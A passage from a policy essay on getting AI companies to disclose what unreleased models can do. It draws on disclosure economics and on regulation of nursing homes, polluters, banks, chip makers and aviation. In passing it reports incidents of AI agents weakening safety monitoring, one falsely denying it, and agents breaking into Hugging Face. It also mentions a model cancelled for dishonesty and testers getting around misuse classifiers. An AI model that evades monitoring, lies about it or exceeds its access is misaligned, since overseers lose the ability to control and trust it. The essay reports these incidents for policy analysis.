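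This process is called unravelling, and *Signaling Games* (Sobel, 2007) traces it to separate 1981 papers by Grossman and Milgrom. It works in reverse when a regulator penalises high capability. The company with the most harmless model proves that its model is harmless, the next company follows, and eventually the regulator can infer that the company still silent has the most dangerous model.

If unravelling worked perfectly, officials would never need to press anyone. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that it often doesn't, because sellers disclose selectively, delay bad news or bury it in complexity. The paper also reports an experiment in which people chose whether to hand decisions to AI systems of uncertain quality. Participants who got no information about individual systems used AI too little when bad systems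 were rare and too much when they were common. CAISI's staff should do better than these participants, but unravelling depends on the audience drawing the right conclusion from silence, and a busy legislator may not draw any conclusion.

### When speaking has a cost

Verrecchia showed in 1983 that a disclosure cost can stop the unravelling. Suppose that speaking costs a company 0.2, mostly through help to rivals. Call this cost c. If every company below some threshold T stays silent, investors value a silent company at the average of that group, T/2. A company exactly at the threshold does equally well either way, so:

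T − c = T/2, which gives T = 2c.

If speaking costs c = 0.2, companies worth less than 0.4 stay silent. A company worth 0.3 would be left with 0.1 after paying to speak, but investors value it at 0.2 if it stays silent.

A regulator has the opposite effect. Suppose a company loses w for each unit of capability that the regulator believes it has, and start with w = 1. Now the companies above the threshold are silent, and their average capability is (1 + T)/2. At the threshold:

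wT + c = w(1 + T)/2, which gives T = 1 − 2c/w.

With c = 0.2, every company with a model above 0.6 stays silent, and these are the companies the regulator most wants to hear from. The regulator can tell that a silent company's model is between 0.6 and 1, but it can't distinguish a fairly strong model from an extremely dangerous one.

Reducing c, the executive's loss from speaking, helps a great deal. If a confidential meeting cuts c to 0.05, the threshold rises to 0.9 and only the top tenth stay silent. An official could also reduce c by asking what a model can do but not how the company built it.

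Leniency has the opposite effect. If the regulator halves w and leaves c at 0.2, the threshold falls to 0.2, so four-fifths of companies stay silent. Companies with fairly harmless models were speaking only to avoid being penalized as if their models were dangerous. When that penalty shrinks, avoiding it is no longer worth 0.2 for many of them. Once w falls to 0.4, no company speaks.

The threshold depends only on the ratio of c to w. A regulator that halves both gets the same amount of disclosure. To be more lenient without learning less, it has to reduce the company's losses to rivals by at least the same proportion.

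If investors and the regulator hear the same statement and matter equally to the company, their reactions cancel out. Speaking still lowers the company's payoff by 0.2, so every company stays silent. If investors matter twice as much as the regulator, only the top fifth of companies speak.

| Who is listening | Disclosure cost | Weight on their beliefs | Who stays silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investors | 0.2 | 1 | Companies below 0.4 |
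| Regulator | 0.2 | 1 | Companies above 0.6 |
| Regulator | 0.05 | 1 | Companies above 0.9 |
| Regulator | 0.2 | 0.5 | Companies above 0.2 |
| Regulator | 0.05 | 0.5 | Companies above 0.8 |
| Both | 0.2 | 1 each | Everyone |
| Both | 0.2 | Investors 1, regulator 0.5 | Companies below 0.8 |

### When the company may not know

Silence is also harder to interpret if the company might have nothing to report. An uninformed company can't prove that it is uninformed, so a company with bad news can stay silent and pass for an uninformed one. Dye introduced this idea in 1985, and Smith sets out the mathematics in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*.

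In the example, suppose speaking is free but there is a one-in-four chance that the company hasn't measured its model's capability. A company that has measured it will then stay silent before the regulator if the capability is above about 0.67. If the chance that the company hasn't measured falls to one in 25, a company that has will stay silent only if the capability is above about 0.83.

AI companies can plausibly plead ignorance early in training, when they really don't know what a model will be able to do. "We haven't tested for that" is believable in the first week but much less so in the third month. The excuse also gives a company a reason to put off tests whose results it would dislike. A duty to report all test results could make this worse, because a company can avoid the duty by not testing. *Essays on Disclosure* (Verrecchia, 2001) notes that economists have studied this effect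 on managers' incentives to gather information. Officials can reduce the problem by agreeing on test dates with companies in advance, since a company that has promised to test for hacking in May can't plausibly plead ignorance in June.

### When outsiders can't check the answer

Most statements about next year's models are cheap talk, which means that the speaker gives up nothing by making them and nobody can check them at the time. Sobel explains that listeners learn nothing from cheap talk if every speaker wants the same response from them. If a regulator restricts companies in proportion to the danger they admit to, they will all say their models are harmless, and the regulator will learn to ignore them. Making the restrictions half as strict doesn't change this, because every company still prefers the lightest ones.

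Leniency can help if it brings the regulator's response closer to what the company thinks is appropriate. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a speaker and a listener who both want a stronger response to a bigger problem but disagree about how strong it should be. In the model, the speaker's messages become more informative as their preferences become more similar.

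Suppose a regulator responds to a model of capability k with restrictions of strength k, while the company would prefer k − 0.3. The company agrees that dangerous models need more restrictions, but always wants milder ones. Each side tries to minimise the square of the distance from its preferred response. The gap of 0.3 is then too wide for any message to be credible. If the regulator credibly commits to k − 0.2, the gap narrows to 0.1 and the company can honestly say whether its model is above or below 0.7. At 0.7 the company likes the regulator's responses to the two messages equally, and above that it prefers the stronger one.

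The regulator learns more but then responds more weakly than it thinks best. In this example, the net gain is small, with its average squared error falling from about 0.083 to 0.071. The leniency also has to be binding, because the regulator will be tempted to go back to full-strength restrictions after hearing the answer, and a company that expects this won't answer honestly.

Executives may disclose more if officials offer help than if officials only keep restrictions mild, because no company has a reason to volunteer for restrictions alone, even light ones. In its March 2025 proposals, OpenAI asked for classified threat intelligence to help companies deal with national security risks. A company whose model can break into power stations has more use for that intelligence than one whose model can't, so a request for it is some evidence of what the company's model can do.

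In a middle case, companies can lie but stand to lose something by it, perhaps because testers will later examine the model. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* analyzes this case. A smaller penalty for telling the truth can help here even if companies all want the same response, because it reduces what they gain by lying without changing what they lose if caught. A forecast that officials can compare with a test result six months later is closer to this case than to pure cheap talk.

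### When two audiences hear the same answer

In *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, Farrell and Gibbons (1989) asked when a speaker will be more honest in public than in private. They found that a second listener can make an answer more credible or destroy its credibility, depending on what the speaker has at stake with each listener.

Suppose a company with a strong model gains 3 if investors believe the model is strong. A company with a weak model would gain only 1 from the same belief, because customers will discover the truth at release. Either company loses 2 if the regulator believes its model is strong. In private, both companies would tell investors that their models are strong and tell the regulator that they are weak, so neither audience could rely on what it heard. In public, both audiences hear the same claim. The strong company then gains 1 overall by saying that its model is strong,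 so it does. The weak company would lose 1 overall by saying the same, so it admits that its model is weak.

Farrell and Gibbons call this mutual discipline. It requires investors' beliefs to be worth more to the strong company than to the weak one. In the earlier example, every company had the same amount at stake, so the effects of the two audiences cancelled out.

A public audience can also keep a company from telling the truth. A company that finds its model deceiving testers might tell a regulator in private, to get help worth 1. If investors would also find out and cut the company's value by 3, it will keep quiet. Farrell and Gibbons call this subversion, and they suggest that negotiations between heads of state would become uninformative in the same way if every statement were public. Closed meetings therefore suit problems a company wants help with, while public statements may be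 more credible when the company is tempted to exaggerate to one audience and play things down to another.

Sometimes the speaker does best by staying vague. Farrell and Gibbons describe a boss who has two candidates for one promotion and keeps both by not telling them who will get it. Altman's comment about "much, much, much more capable models" may have worked similarly, since it was enough to impress an investor but too vague to justify a restriction.

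### Timing in a research race

The discussion so far has assumed that companies have one chance to speak. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (Song and Zhao, 2018) models two firms that can choose when to announce a result. The firms compete through two stages of research, and neither knows whether the first stage is solvable. A firm that solves it can announce the solution and take the credit, but its rival can then start on the second stage too. Or the firm can keep quiet and work on the second stage alone, but it must share the credit for the first if its rival also solves it.

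Song and Zhao find that firms announce early successes, hide later ones and give up if they have found nothing after long enough. Early on, a firm gains little by hiding its success, because its rival still has good reason to keep trying. Later, the rival may be close to concluding that the problem is impossible, so a successful firm keeps quiet and hopes the rival will quit.

Two of Song and Zhao's assumptions fit AI companies poorly. In their model, an announcement gives rivals the whole solution, but a company can announce that its AI finds security flaws without explaining how it trained the AI. The leading companies also show little sign of quitting, which removes much of the reason for hiding a late success. Song and Zhao cite another model with the opposite pattern, in which researchers hide a result while it grows more valuable and announce it once it is mature. OpenAI's habit of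 publishing finished proofs from unreleased models looks more like that. Neither model is a sound basis for predicting when a particular company will speak, but researchers sometimes hide successes in both, so silence about a research problem is not a reliable sign of failure.

### Where the simple model breaks down

The worked example assumes that everyone agrees on a single measure of capability. But investors may care most about whether a model can do office work, and regulators about whether it can help make a virus, so a company can satisfy one group without telling the other what it wants to know. Having several measures can also help. Sobel describes work by Chakraborty and Harbaugh showing that a speaker can sometimes credibly rank two things even if no claim about either one alone would be credible. An executive who won't give a believable account of how dangerous the next model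 is might still say honestly that hacking worries the company more than biology does, and a testing body could use that to decide whom to hire.

The example also assumes that every company loses the same amount by speaking. Smith notes that such models are often criticised for this, and that their predictions change considerably once they include rivals' reactions. He describes work by Wagenhofer in which another party may take an action that hurts the company, and is more likely to do so after better news. In some cases, the company then discloses only moderate results. It hides weak ones because they disappoint investors, and very strong ones because they would trigger the action. For AI companies, that action could be a rival's crash programme or a government order. If Wagenhofer's pattern applies, officials will hear about moderate progress but not about breakthroughs.

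Verrecchia notes that the harm from helping rivals fades over time, which can explain why firms delay news that they will eventually have to release. An AI company loses little by describing a model on launch day, when rivals can try it themselves. This may be the simplest explanation for why companies say much more at release than beforehand.

The model also fails to predict much of the bad news that companies volunteer. Smith suggests that managers may disclose it because they want a reputation for openness or fear being sued for staying silent. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) suggests that firms may also disclose bad news when their disclosure costs are uncertain. OpenAI's announcement that it had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra because the model was sometimes dishonest is hard to explain if executives care only about what investors think this month. Verrecchia considers that assumption the thorniest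 problem in the early research. The assumption fits a chief executive who is about to sell shares better than one who expects to deal with the same officials for ten years.

### Hype and regulatory capture

Critics say AI companies' warnings are a kind of advertising. The Star's *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers* reported several of these charges in June 2026, just after the two companies announced plans to go public. Gary Marcus, an academic and critic of AI hype, said talk of a slowdown "comes off to me as pre-IPO marketing". David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's top AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" to win regulation that would sideline its competitors. The AI researcher Yann LeCun has argued much the same.

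The companies' best reply is that their warnings hurt them, which is true of some warnings but not others. When OpenAI warned about Astra's hacking abilities, it slowed the model's development and paused some of its own internal work. Anthropic revealed in April that its unreleased Mythos model had found security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. According to Axios, this pushed the administration to act as the industry's gatekeeper, and in June the Commerce Department barred foreigners from using Anthropic's most powerful models. Anthropic may not have foreseen the ban, and the April announcement may not have caused it, but a company that wanted only publicity could have found a safer way to get it.

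Anthropic risked much less with its June proposal for a pause. The pause would apply only if no competitor took advantage of it, and The Star reported a widespread view that this condition is nearly impossible to meet soon. The proposal could still be sincere, since a company that stopped alone might lose its place to a less careful one. But a company that didn't mean it could have made the same offer without risking anything, so outsiders learn little from it about what Anthropic expects its next model to do.

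Exaggeration has not held up well as an explanation of the companies' main claims in 2026. In March 2025 Anthropic told the White House that it expected systems matching Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027. In November 2026 Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude's help, and the developers of Lean confirmed the proof, so the forecast looks good, at least in mathematics. Some claims were inflated, such as Weil's announcement about the ten unsolved problems. Accurate claims can still have a commercial motive, because a company with an impressive model can advertise it by telling the truth. The motive is more likely to affect which true things the company leaves out.

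In March 2025, OpenAI wanted cooperation to remain voluntary, and Google warned against "overbroad disclosure requirements". This is nearly the opposite of what we would expect from companies trying to capture their regulator, which would ask for rules that hurt their rivals more than themselves. Transformer concluded that this refuted the idea that companies had talked up AI risk to protect themselves from competition.

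That is fair for OpenAI and Google, but less so for Anthropic, the company Sacks accused. Anthropic argued that developers like itself should have to test their systems if evidence showed that those systems posed critical national security risks, and it asked for tighter controls on chip exports. Both policies could make the world safer, but they could also help Anthropic, since a large company can afford testing more easily than a small one and export controls hold back Chinese competitors. Its motives are hard to separate on this evidence. A proposal that exempted small developers would be harder to explain as an attempt to keep them out.

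The same submissions provide clearer evidence about candour. The five-page introduction to OpenAI's submission didn't mention AI risks, although Altman had said a couple of years earlier that AI could mean "lights out for everybody". An OpenAI employee defended the document by saying that the company was tailoring its message to its audience. Transformer objected that nobody who read it would learn what OpenAI's leaders actually expected. An official preparing to meet an executive can check for this kind of tailoring by comparing what the company has recently told investors, recruits and other governments about the same model.

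## Choose between a friendly and a firm approach

Studies of nursing homes, polluters and banks suggest that officials questioning AI executives should listen respectfully, check the answers strictly and keep the power to demand information in reserve. Australian nursing homes improved more when managers felt that inspectors had listened to them. But American factories reported more of their own violations after regulators had put pressure on them, though most of those violations were minor.

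Nobody seems to have run a comparable study on AI executives, so all of this evidence comes from other settings. Some of it also measures how well organisations behaved rather than how much they revealed.

### The case for being friendly

The argument for non-confrontational engagement depends on five claims:

1. Executives have useful information about upcoming capabilities that they could share at little cost.
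2. They withhold some of it because they fear that someone will use it against them.
3. A cooperative meeting reduces that fear.
4. What executives then add is candid, rather than just plentiful.
5. The people asking lose little leverage by being friendly.

The claim about candour is the easiest to overlook. An official might have a pleasant meeting and receive forty pages of new material with nothing about the one model that worries the company's staff.

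### Which answers are cheap

Disclosing some information about unreleased models would burden companies very little. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) lists what companies could reveal about the models their staff use for sensitive work such as AI research. Test scores are among the least burdensome items. Companies already report results on RE-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro, which test AI research and software engineering, when they release a model, and Anthropic published detailed scores for Mythos before releasing it. The paper proposes that companies report scores for internal models after every major update or every 90 days, whichever comes first.

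Other answers are riskier to make public. If a company revealed that it had moved much of its computing power to internal models, rivals might feel they had to speed up their own research. Charnock and colleagues suggest giving the public a rough summary and saving the details for regulators or for outsiders who have signed confidentiality agreements. Anthropic has already done something similar with the evaluator METR, giving it existing internal documents and answering written and spoken questions about the risks from its models.

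Companies can gain from sharing too. Anthropic and OpenAI gave British and American government testers non-public versions of the classifiers meant to catch misuse. The testers found ways around them, and the companies used the findings to strengthen their safeguards.

The answers that are easiest for companies to give may also be the least useful. An official can learn little about next year's model from this month's scores, and a company's plans are what its rivals would most like to see. A short delay before publication protects the company, but it could also make the information too late to act on. Plans are therefore better discussed in a confidential meeting than published in a report.

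Officials may also not know enough to ask for information that is easy to get. In *Debatable* (Chalfant 2026), Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS argues that governments are so far behind on AI that they often don't know what questions to ask. Nathan Leamer, who runs a group affiliated with a pro-AI political fund, calls it a "dangerous fantasy" to regulate AI while keeping its builders at arm's length. Leamer's group has an obvious interest in the industry's access to lawmakers, but Jeff Hauser, a critic of corporate influence who leads the Revolving Door Project, partly agrees with him. Hauser wants the government to collect as much information from companies as it can without letting them write the rules.

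So the disagreement is mostly about who decides, and officials can keep that separate from who informs them. They might ask an executive at one company what officials should worry about, then put the resulting questions to all the other companies.

### Fear or dishonesty?

Executives have some reason to fear the person asking. If a company's models work for days with little human review, the company can keep this from the public by telling only a regulator. But the regulator may be alarmed too, and Charnock and colleagues concede that confidentiality can't remove that risk. This supports the claim that fear keeps executives quiet. It also means a friendly official can't honestly promise that an answer will have no consequences.

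*Workable Plans Will Involve Telling AI Companies "No"*, from the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has a less sympathetic explanation. It argues that the heads of the top AI companies don't seem honest or rule-abiding enough to make deals with, and describes their public writing as heavy on spin, with claims that change with political convenience. If this is right, executives mislead people because it works, and a kinder meeting would only give them another chance to do it. The site makes one exception, with low confidence, for Demis Hassabis, who led Google DeepMind at the time and was the only lab head its authors had seen consistently keep his word.

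Outsiders can't check a judgment that rests partly on private dealings. But OpenAI left AI risks out of the introduction to its 2025 policy submission. This is the sort of tailoring the site complains about, so officials should take the warning seriously.

However, the warning applies more to seeking executives' consent than to asking them for information. The site mainly warns that governments will adopt plans that fail if Sam Altman says no, and asking Altman what OpenAI's next model can do doesn't give him a veto. Officials also don't need to trust him if they can check the answer. Even the global halt that the site recommends would require somebody to find out what each company was training. The experts the site suggests consulting, on chips, data centres and monitoring, could help officials notice when an executive's account is implausible, as could the independent researchers it suggests.

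### What happened when inspectors trusted nursing homes

An executive may doubt that a friendly tone is worth trusting, because the official who promises cooperation today can't control what a prosecutor does next year. The best-known evidence that friendliness can still work comes from Australian nursing homes, whose managers also knew the government could punish them. The government could stop paying for new residents or withdraw all its funding, and a state could revoke a home's licence.

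In 1987 the federal government took over inspections from the states and introduced 31 standards on matters such as health care, privacy and safety. At least two inspectors, one of them a nurse, spent an average of six and a half hours in each home. They rated it on every standard, discussed the ratings with staff and agreed on what the home would fix. Makkai and Braithwaite (1996), in *Procedural Justice and Regulatory Compliance*, scored each home by how many of the 31 standards it met. They began with 410 homes and measured the change in 341 that were inspected again, usually 18 to 20 months later. They also interviewed the directors, often for up to three hours.

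*Trust and Compliance* (Braithwaite, 1994), a paper from the same project, found that homes did better after inspections in which managers felt the inspectors had treated them as trustworthy. But the inspectors were more distrustful towards homes already at risk of slipping into poor care, so distrust may have been partly a response to decline rather than a cause of it.

To find out which kind of friendliness matters, Makkai and Braithwaite's 1996 paper asked directors whether inspectors were consistent, unbiased, respectful of their rights and open to correcting mistakes, and whether directors had any influence over the process. Of these, only influence was associated with improvement in the home. Directors scored high on influence if they agreed, for example, that inspectors had taken notice of what they said. Directors also rated the first team on a seven-point scale from courteous to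 rude, but this rating didn't predict whether the home improved.

The timing is a problem because directors answered the questions about influence after the second inspection. A director whose home had just received a good score might well remember the inspectors as good listeners.

In the same homes, Braithwaite and Makkai's *Testing an expected utility model of corporate deterrence* found some evidence that homes complied more when managers thought inspectors would detect violations, but no evidence that the severity of the penalties mattered. Compliance improved most after visits from inspection teams that openly disapproved of bad care but treated managers with respect. It fell after visits from teams that treated managers as bad people, and the results for tolerant teams were in between.

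This suggests that officials meeting an AI executive need to do more than be polite. They could show the company a draft of their conclusions and correct it where the company has evidence, so that the executive can see that speaking up changes something. But the inspectors in Australia could walk through the building and see conditions for themselves. The study also measured whether managers improved care, not whether they revealed problems that the inspectors would otherwise have missed.

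### Polluters confessed mostly to small things

The US Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) Audit Policy comes closer to testing disclosure. A company that finds its own violation, reports it promptly and fixes it pays a lower fine. The EPA has cited the policy's record as proof that it works.

*Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) compared the violations that companies reported themselves with those that the EPA found through ordinary enforcement. The self-reported violations were typically less serious and more often involved paperwork, such as a missing report. This is the best evidence against the claim that the extra information people give in a cooperative setting is candid. Companies might have quietly fixed their worst problems or avoided looking for them, or perhaps ordinary enforcement concentrates on serious cases. In any of these cases, the number of self-reports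 would be a poor guide to how much pollution the EPA was still missing.

An AI company could easily follow the same pattern, volunteering dozens of benchmark scores and several small bugs but leaving out early evidence that its newest model behaves differently when there is no sign that it is being monitored. Officials should therefore judge a friendly approach by how many unwelcome facts the company discloses rather than by how many pages it provides.

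*Coerced Confessions* (Toffel and Short, 2008) examined why companies report their own violations, using data on those that used the Audit Policy. Facilities were more likely to report themselves if regulators had recently taken enforcement action against them, and if they would get immunity from prosecution for what they reported. Fear and reassurance both seem to have helped, which fits badly with the idea that companies talk once regulators stop pressing them.

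*Corporate self-policing and the environment*, by contrast, found no evidence that inspections and enforcement led to more self-reporting. The study compared all 551 companies that reported a violation under the policy between October 1998 and September 2000 with a random sample of 551 that regulators had caught in the same period. But this comparison makes such an effect hard to detect. Inspection is one of the main ways a company gets caught, so the second group had probably been inspected often too. Like Pfaff and Sanchirico, the study found that companies used the policy more for violations of reporting rules than for serious violations involving emissions or permits.

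*Virtue or else*, in Stanford Social Innovation Review, describes later work by Short and Toffel on whether companies keep their promises to police themselves. They found that attention from regulators mattered more than threats, much as detection mattered more than severity in the nursing homes. Short adds that activists can also watch companies, and independent evaluators and journalists could do the same for AI.

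Self-reporting also helped regulators predict a company's future conduct, though only for some companies. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2008) found that facilities that joined the programme later had fewer abnormal releases of toxic pollution. There was strong evidence of improvement at facilities with clean past records, but none at the others. Regulators sensibly inspected the clean facilities less often but did not significantly reduce their scrutiny of those with poor records.

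Toffel and Short explain that an act of openness can separate good companies from bad ones only if bad companies find it too burdensome to imitate. Many voluntary programmes fail this test because agencies make joining as easy as possible. The EPA's WasteWise programme, for example, let companies join by filling in a short online form and do nothing more.

The voluntary accord that the leaders of six technology companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026 may have the same weakness. According to AI Central, a newsletter that sees the companies' safety campaign as an attempt to shut out competitors, the accord is 308 words long, sets no deadlines or penalties, and asks for controls that all the signatories already had. A careless company would have had little trouble signing it. An official would learn more from an offer that a careless company would hate to make, such as giving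 outside testers regular access to models in training.

### Strict supervisors got more accurate numbers from banks

Being friendly could also reduce officials' leverage. In the disclosure model, fewer companies come forward when a regulator becomes more lenient without lowering what they lose to rivals. Bank supervision offers a real-world test of strictness, because many American commercial banks have both a state and a federal supervisor.

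Costello, Granja and Weber (2019), in *Do Strict Regulators Increase the Transparency of Banks?*, used this overlap. State and federal supervisors each give a bank a confidential rating of its condition. If a state's supervisors regularly rate banks more generously than federal supervisors rate them, the state is probably lenient. Comparing ratings of the same bank avoids confusing strict supervisors with supervisors who happen to have weak banks.

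Chicago Booth's *Would Stricter Regulators Prevent the Next Financial Crisis?* reports that from 2001 to 2010, banks with stricter state supervisors were significantly more likely to correct their published accounts and report lower income. The researchers focused on errors that had made a bank's capital, its cushion against losses, look larger than it was. The effect became stronger and statistically significant in 2007, when the first signs of the housing crisis appeared, and weakened after 2008, when even lenient supervisors had started paying attention. It was strongest for banks with riskier assets.

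Costello and colleagues conclude that strict supervisors gave little weight to one possible reason for leniency toward troubled banks, the fear of frightening depositors. An AI regulator may be similarly tempted to keep quiet about an alarming model, and the banking evidence suggests that strict officials can resist that temptation.

Banks may be worst at reporting the problems that supervisors most need to hear about. *Financial statements and reality* looked at corrections to banks' quarterly accounts. Banks with new or growing problems often understated them by a lot, intentionally or not, and inspections played a significant part in uncovering them. The equivalent in AI would be a dangerous ability that has only just begun to show up in tests.

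These studies support a firm approach to facts that officials can examine, but they offer much less evidence about forecasts. A bank's quarterly report contains hundreds of defined items, and a supervisor who finds a bad loan can order the bank to correct the figure, but no supervisor can order an AI company to correct its guess about next year's model. The corrections also don't show that strict supervisors made bankers more open, since the supervisors may just have found more errors.

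### Start with persuasion and keep the penalties

The law professor Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite combined the two approaches in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). They pictured a regulator's options as a pyramid, according to Regulatory Frontlines' *Responsive regulation in practice* (2020). At the bottom, the regulator explains a rule and tries to persuade the company to follow it. If that fails, the regulator sends a warning letter or imposes a civil penalty. Criminal penalties and the loss of a licence are at the top.

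The regulator normally starts at the bottom of the pyramid and moves up only when gentler methods fail. In *Responsive regulation*, Braithwaite argues that companies cooperate at the bottom because they know the regulator can escalate. He also thinks that listening matters more than the pyramid. His nursing home results led him to recommend the same approach, trying dialogue and trust first and escalating if a company abuses that trust.

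An official might begin by inviting an AI company executive to explain what the company's next model can do. If the answer is vague, the official could send precise written questions with a deadline, then ask for access to the model, and only then use a legal power to demand documents.

Two things make this harder with AI companies than with nursing homes. The first is that the American pyramid has a wide gap in the middle, between voluntary testing and measures like the June 2026 ban on foreigners using Anthropic's most powerful models. If a regulator must mainly choose between making a polite request and taking a product off the market, a company can't easily predict how the regulator will respond to a disappointing answer. Smaller penalties would make a friendly approach more credible, because officials could realistically use them.

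The other difficulty is knowing when persuasion has failed. An inspector can return to a nursing home and see whether the staff have fixed the fire exits, but an official who hears that "nothing unusual" has come up in training can't see what the executive left out. The official may keep relying on persuasion for months without realising that it isn't working. To use responsive regulation, officials need some way to compare executives' answers with later evidence, such as test results from the same model.

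Friendly regulators may also grow too close to the companies they regulate. Braithwaite proposes bringing in third parties, because he expects money to corrupt any arrangement between only the state and business. For AI, that could mean inviting an independent researcher to some meetings, although executives may then say less about secrets that rivals would value.

### The 2021 request to chip makers

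In 2021 the US government tried a version of this on an industry with very valuable secrets. Car makers were stopping production because they couldn't get enough computer chips, and officials didn't know where the shortage was coming from. In September, the Commerce Department asked chip makers and their customers to answer questions about their stocks, orders, delivery times and largest customers by 8 November. Answering was voluntary, but Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned that she had other tools to get the data if companies refused. Officials had discussed the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president wide powers over industry.

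Companies in Taiwan and South Korea worried about revealing their customers' secrets. More than 150 companies and other organisations responded, including nearly every major chip producer, although TSMC, the largest contract manufacturer, said it had left out data on individual customers. In January 2022 the department reported that the typical chip buyer's stock of important chips had fallen from 40 days' supply in 2019 to less than five. This finding was specific and useful because it meant that a few weeks' closure at one foreign plant could shut an American factory.

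The threat probably helped, but we can't tell how much. Many companies might have answered without it, because chip buyers wanted the government to end the shortage and chip makers were hoping for $52 billion in subsidies that Congress was considering. As in the evidence on self-reported pollution, the companies took part but withheld what they considered most sensitive. They were also describing their current inventories, which is easier than predicting what an unfinished product will do.

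AI officials could question both sellers and buyers, as the department did, and compare their accounts of the same market. Chip makers and data-centre operators know a good deal about how much computing power each AI company has ordered. If an executive describes modest plans while the company is buying three times as many chips as last year, an official can ask the executive to explain the difference.

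### What the law already makes AI companies report

In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed using the Defense Production Act to make AI companies report every quarter on any very large training run they planned for the next six months. The department could then have sent them questions about topics such as safety tests and security, and they would have had 30 days to answer. The rule would have covered plans as well as existing models, which is rare. President Trump revoked the executive order behind the proposal in January 2025, and the rule never took effect.

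| Rule | What developers must tell officials about unreleased models | When |
|---|---|---|
| US proposal of 2024 (lapsed) | Planned training runs that use more than 10²⁶ calculations, then answers to follow-up questions | Every quarter, for the next six months |
| EU AI Act | That a model has used, or will use, more than 10²⁵ calculations in training | Within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that the model will reach it |
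| California's SB 53 | Summaries of the company's assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, and critical safety incidents | Normally every three months for the summaries, and within 15 days for incidents |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Critical safety incidents | Within 72 hours |

The EU's notice can arrive early, because companies plan their computing power before they begin training. But officials mainly learn from it how large a model is, and they still have to ask what the company expects the model to do. California's summaries are closer to what officials want, because they cover models the public can't use. Charnock and colleagues point out that neither SB 53 nor the EU's code of practice for AI developers specifies what companies should disclose about their internal models. A company could probably comply by writing a few general paragraphs.

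SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from a company's models, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. An executive who lies about a dangerous model exposes the company to a fine of up to $1 million, while one whose honest forecast turns out wrong should be safe. The fine is tiny for a company with billions in revenue, so the embarrassment of a court case may matter more. Executives can still avoid the risk by saying something true but vague.

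Friendly meetings and legal duties can support each other. The law can require companies to give officials a document on a fixed date, and a meeting lets officials ask about anything unclear in it. IFP, a think tank, recommends that companies publish information about how far AI has automated their research, and that Congress require transparency about how they manage the risks. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wants to go further. Its October 2026 framework would make companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*.

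### The FTC inquiry

Events in September 2026 gave some support to executives who feared that their disclosures could cause trouble. Keith (2026) reported in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, had confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had unexpectedly interacted with several US government websites.

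However, NDTV Profit's *US FTC Launches Sweeping Probe Into OpenAI, Anthropic, Other AI Labs* says that FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson began the inquiry before OpenAI revealed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July. An executive would therefore be wrong to believe that OpenAI's honesty brought on the investigation.

About two weeks after confirming the inquiry, the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic legal demands for documents. CBS News confirmed this with the agency in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Each demand was more than 50 pages long and covered safety incidents, safeguards and marketing, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. The FTC also intended to question senior executives under oath. Ferguson had suggested in September that developers should be liable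 for harm when agents they instruct in cybersecurity tests hack someone. A company lawyer who read that would probably want to review the next incident report before its release.

So far there is little sign that the inquiry has made companies publish less. ABC News reported that on 20 October, after the demands had arrived, OpenAI described two recent cases in which its agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring, and that in one case the agent had falsely denied doing so. In November OpenAI published its agents' success rates on research tasks. The inquiry may even have encouraged disclosure, as enforcement apparently did among polluters. AI Central reports that the FTC is looking at the companies' disclosure practices, so keeping an incident secret could now be riskier than publishing it. OpenAI may also have seen little point in hiding incidents that the FTC could find in its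 files.

Some kinds of chilling would not show up in public reports. An executive who had become more cautious could keep publishing incident reports but stop mentioning early hunches to officials, and nobody outside those conversations would notice. Companies might also share less with independent evaluators. The FTC is expected to examine METR as part of the inquiry, and if it can demand METR's files, companies have a reason to give METR fewer documents.

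## What aviation shows about reporting without punishment

American pilots routinely report their own mistakes to the government, because the agency that receives the reports can't punish them and removes their names. But under the same regulator, Boeing staff withheld what they knew about a new aircraft's flight-control software when disclosing it might have reduced sales. An AI executive with a model in training is in a position much more like Boeing's than a pilot's.

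### The near miss that other airlines didn't hear about

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles Airport in Virginia hit a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) explains that there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

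The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a voluntary reporting programme in spring 1975. Because the FAA also fines pilots and suspends their licences, it soon decided that people would report more if another organisation received the reports. NASA, which does aviation research but has no role in enforcement, designed the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) and has run it since April 1976.

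### What happens to a report

Anyone can file a report about a mistake, a near miss or something that looks dangerous. Of the 8,846 reports that arrived in February 2026, airline and air-taxi pilots wrote 4,695 and flight attendants 1,302. Most of the rest came from private pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and dispatchers.

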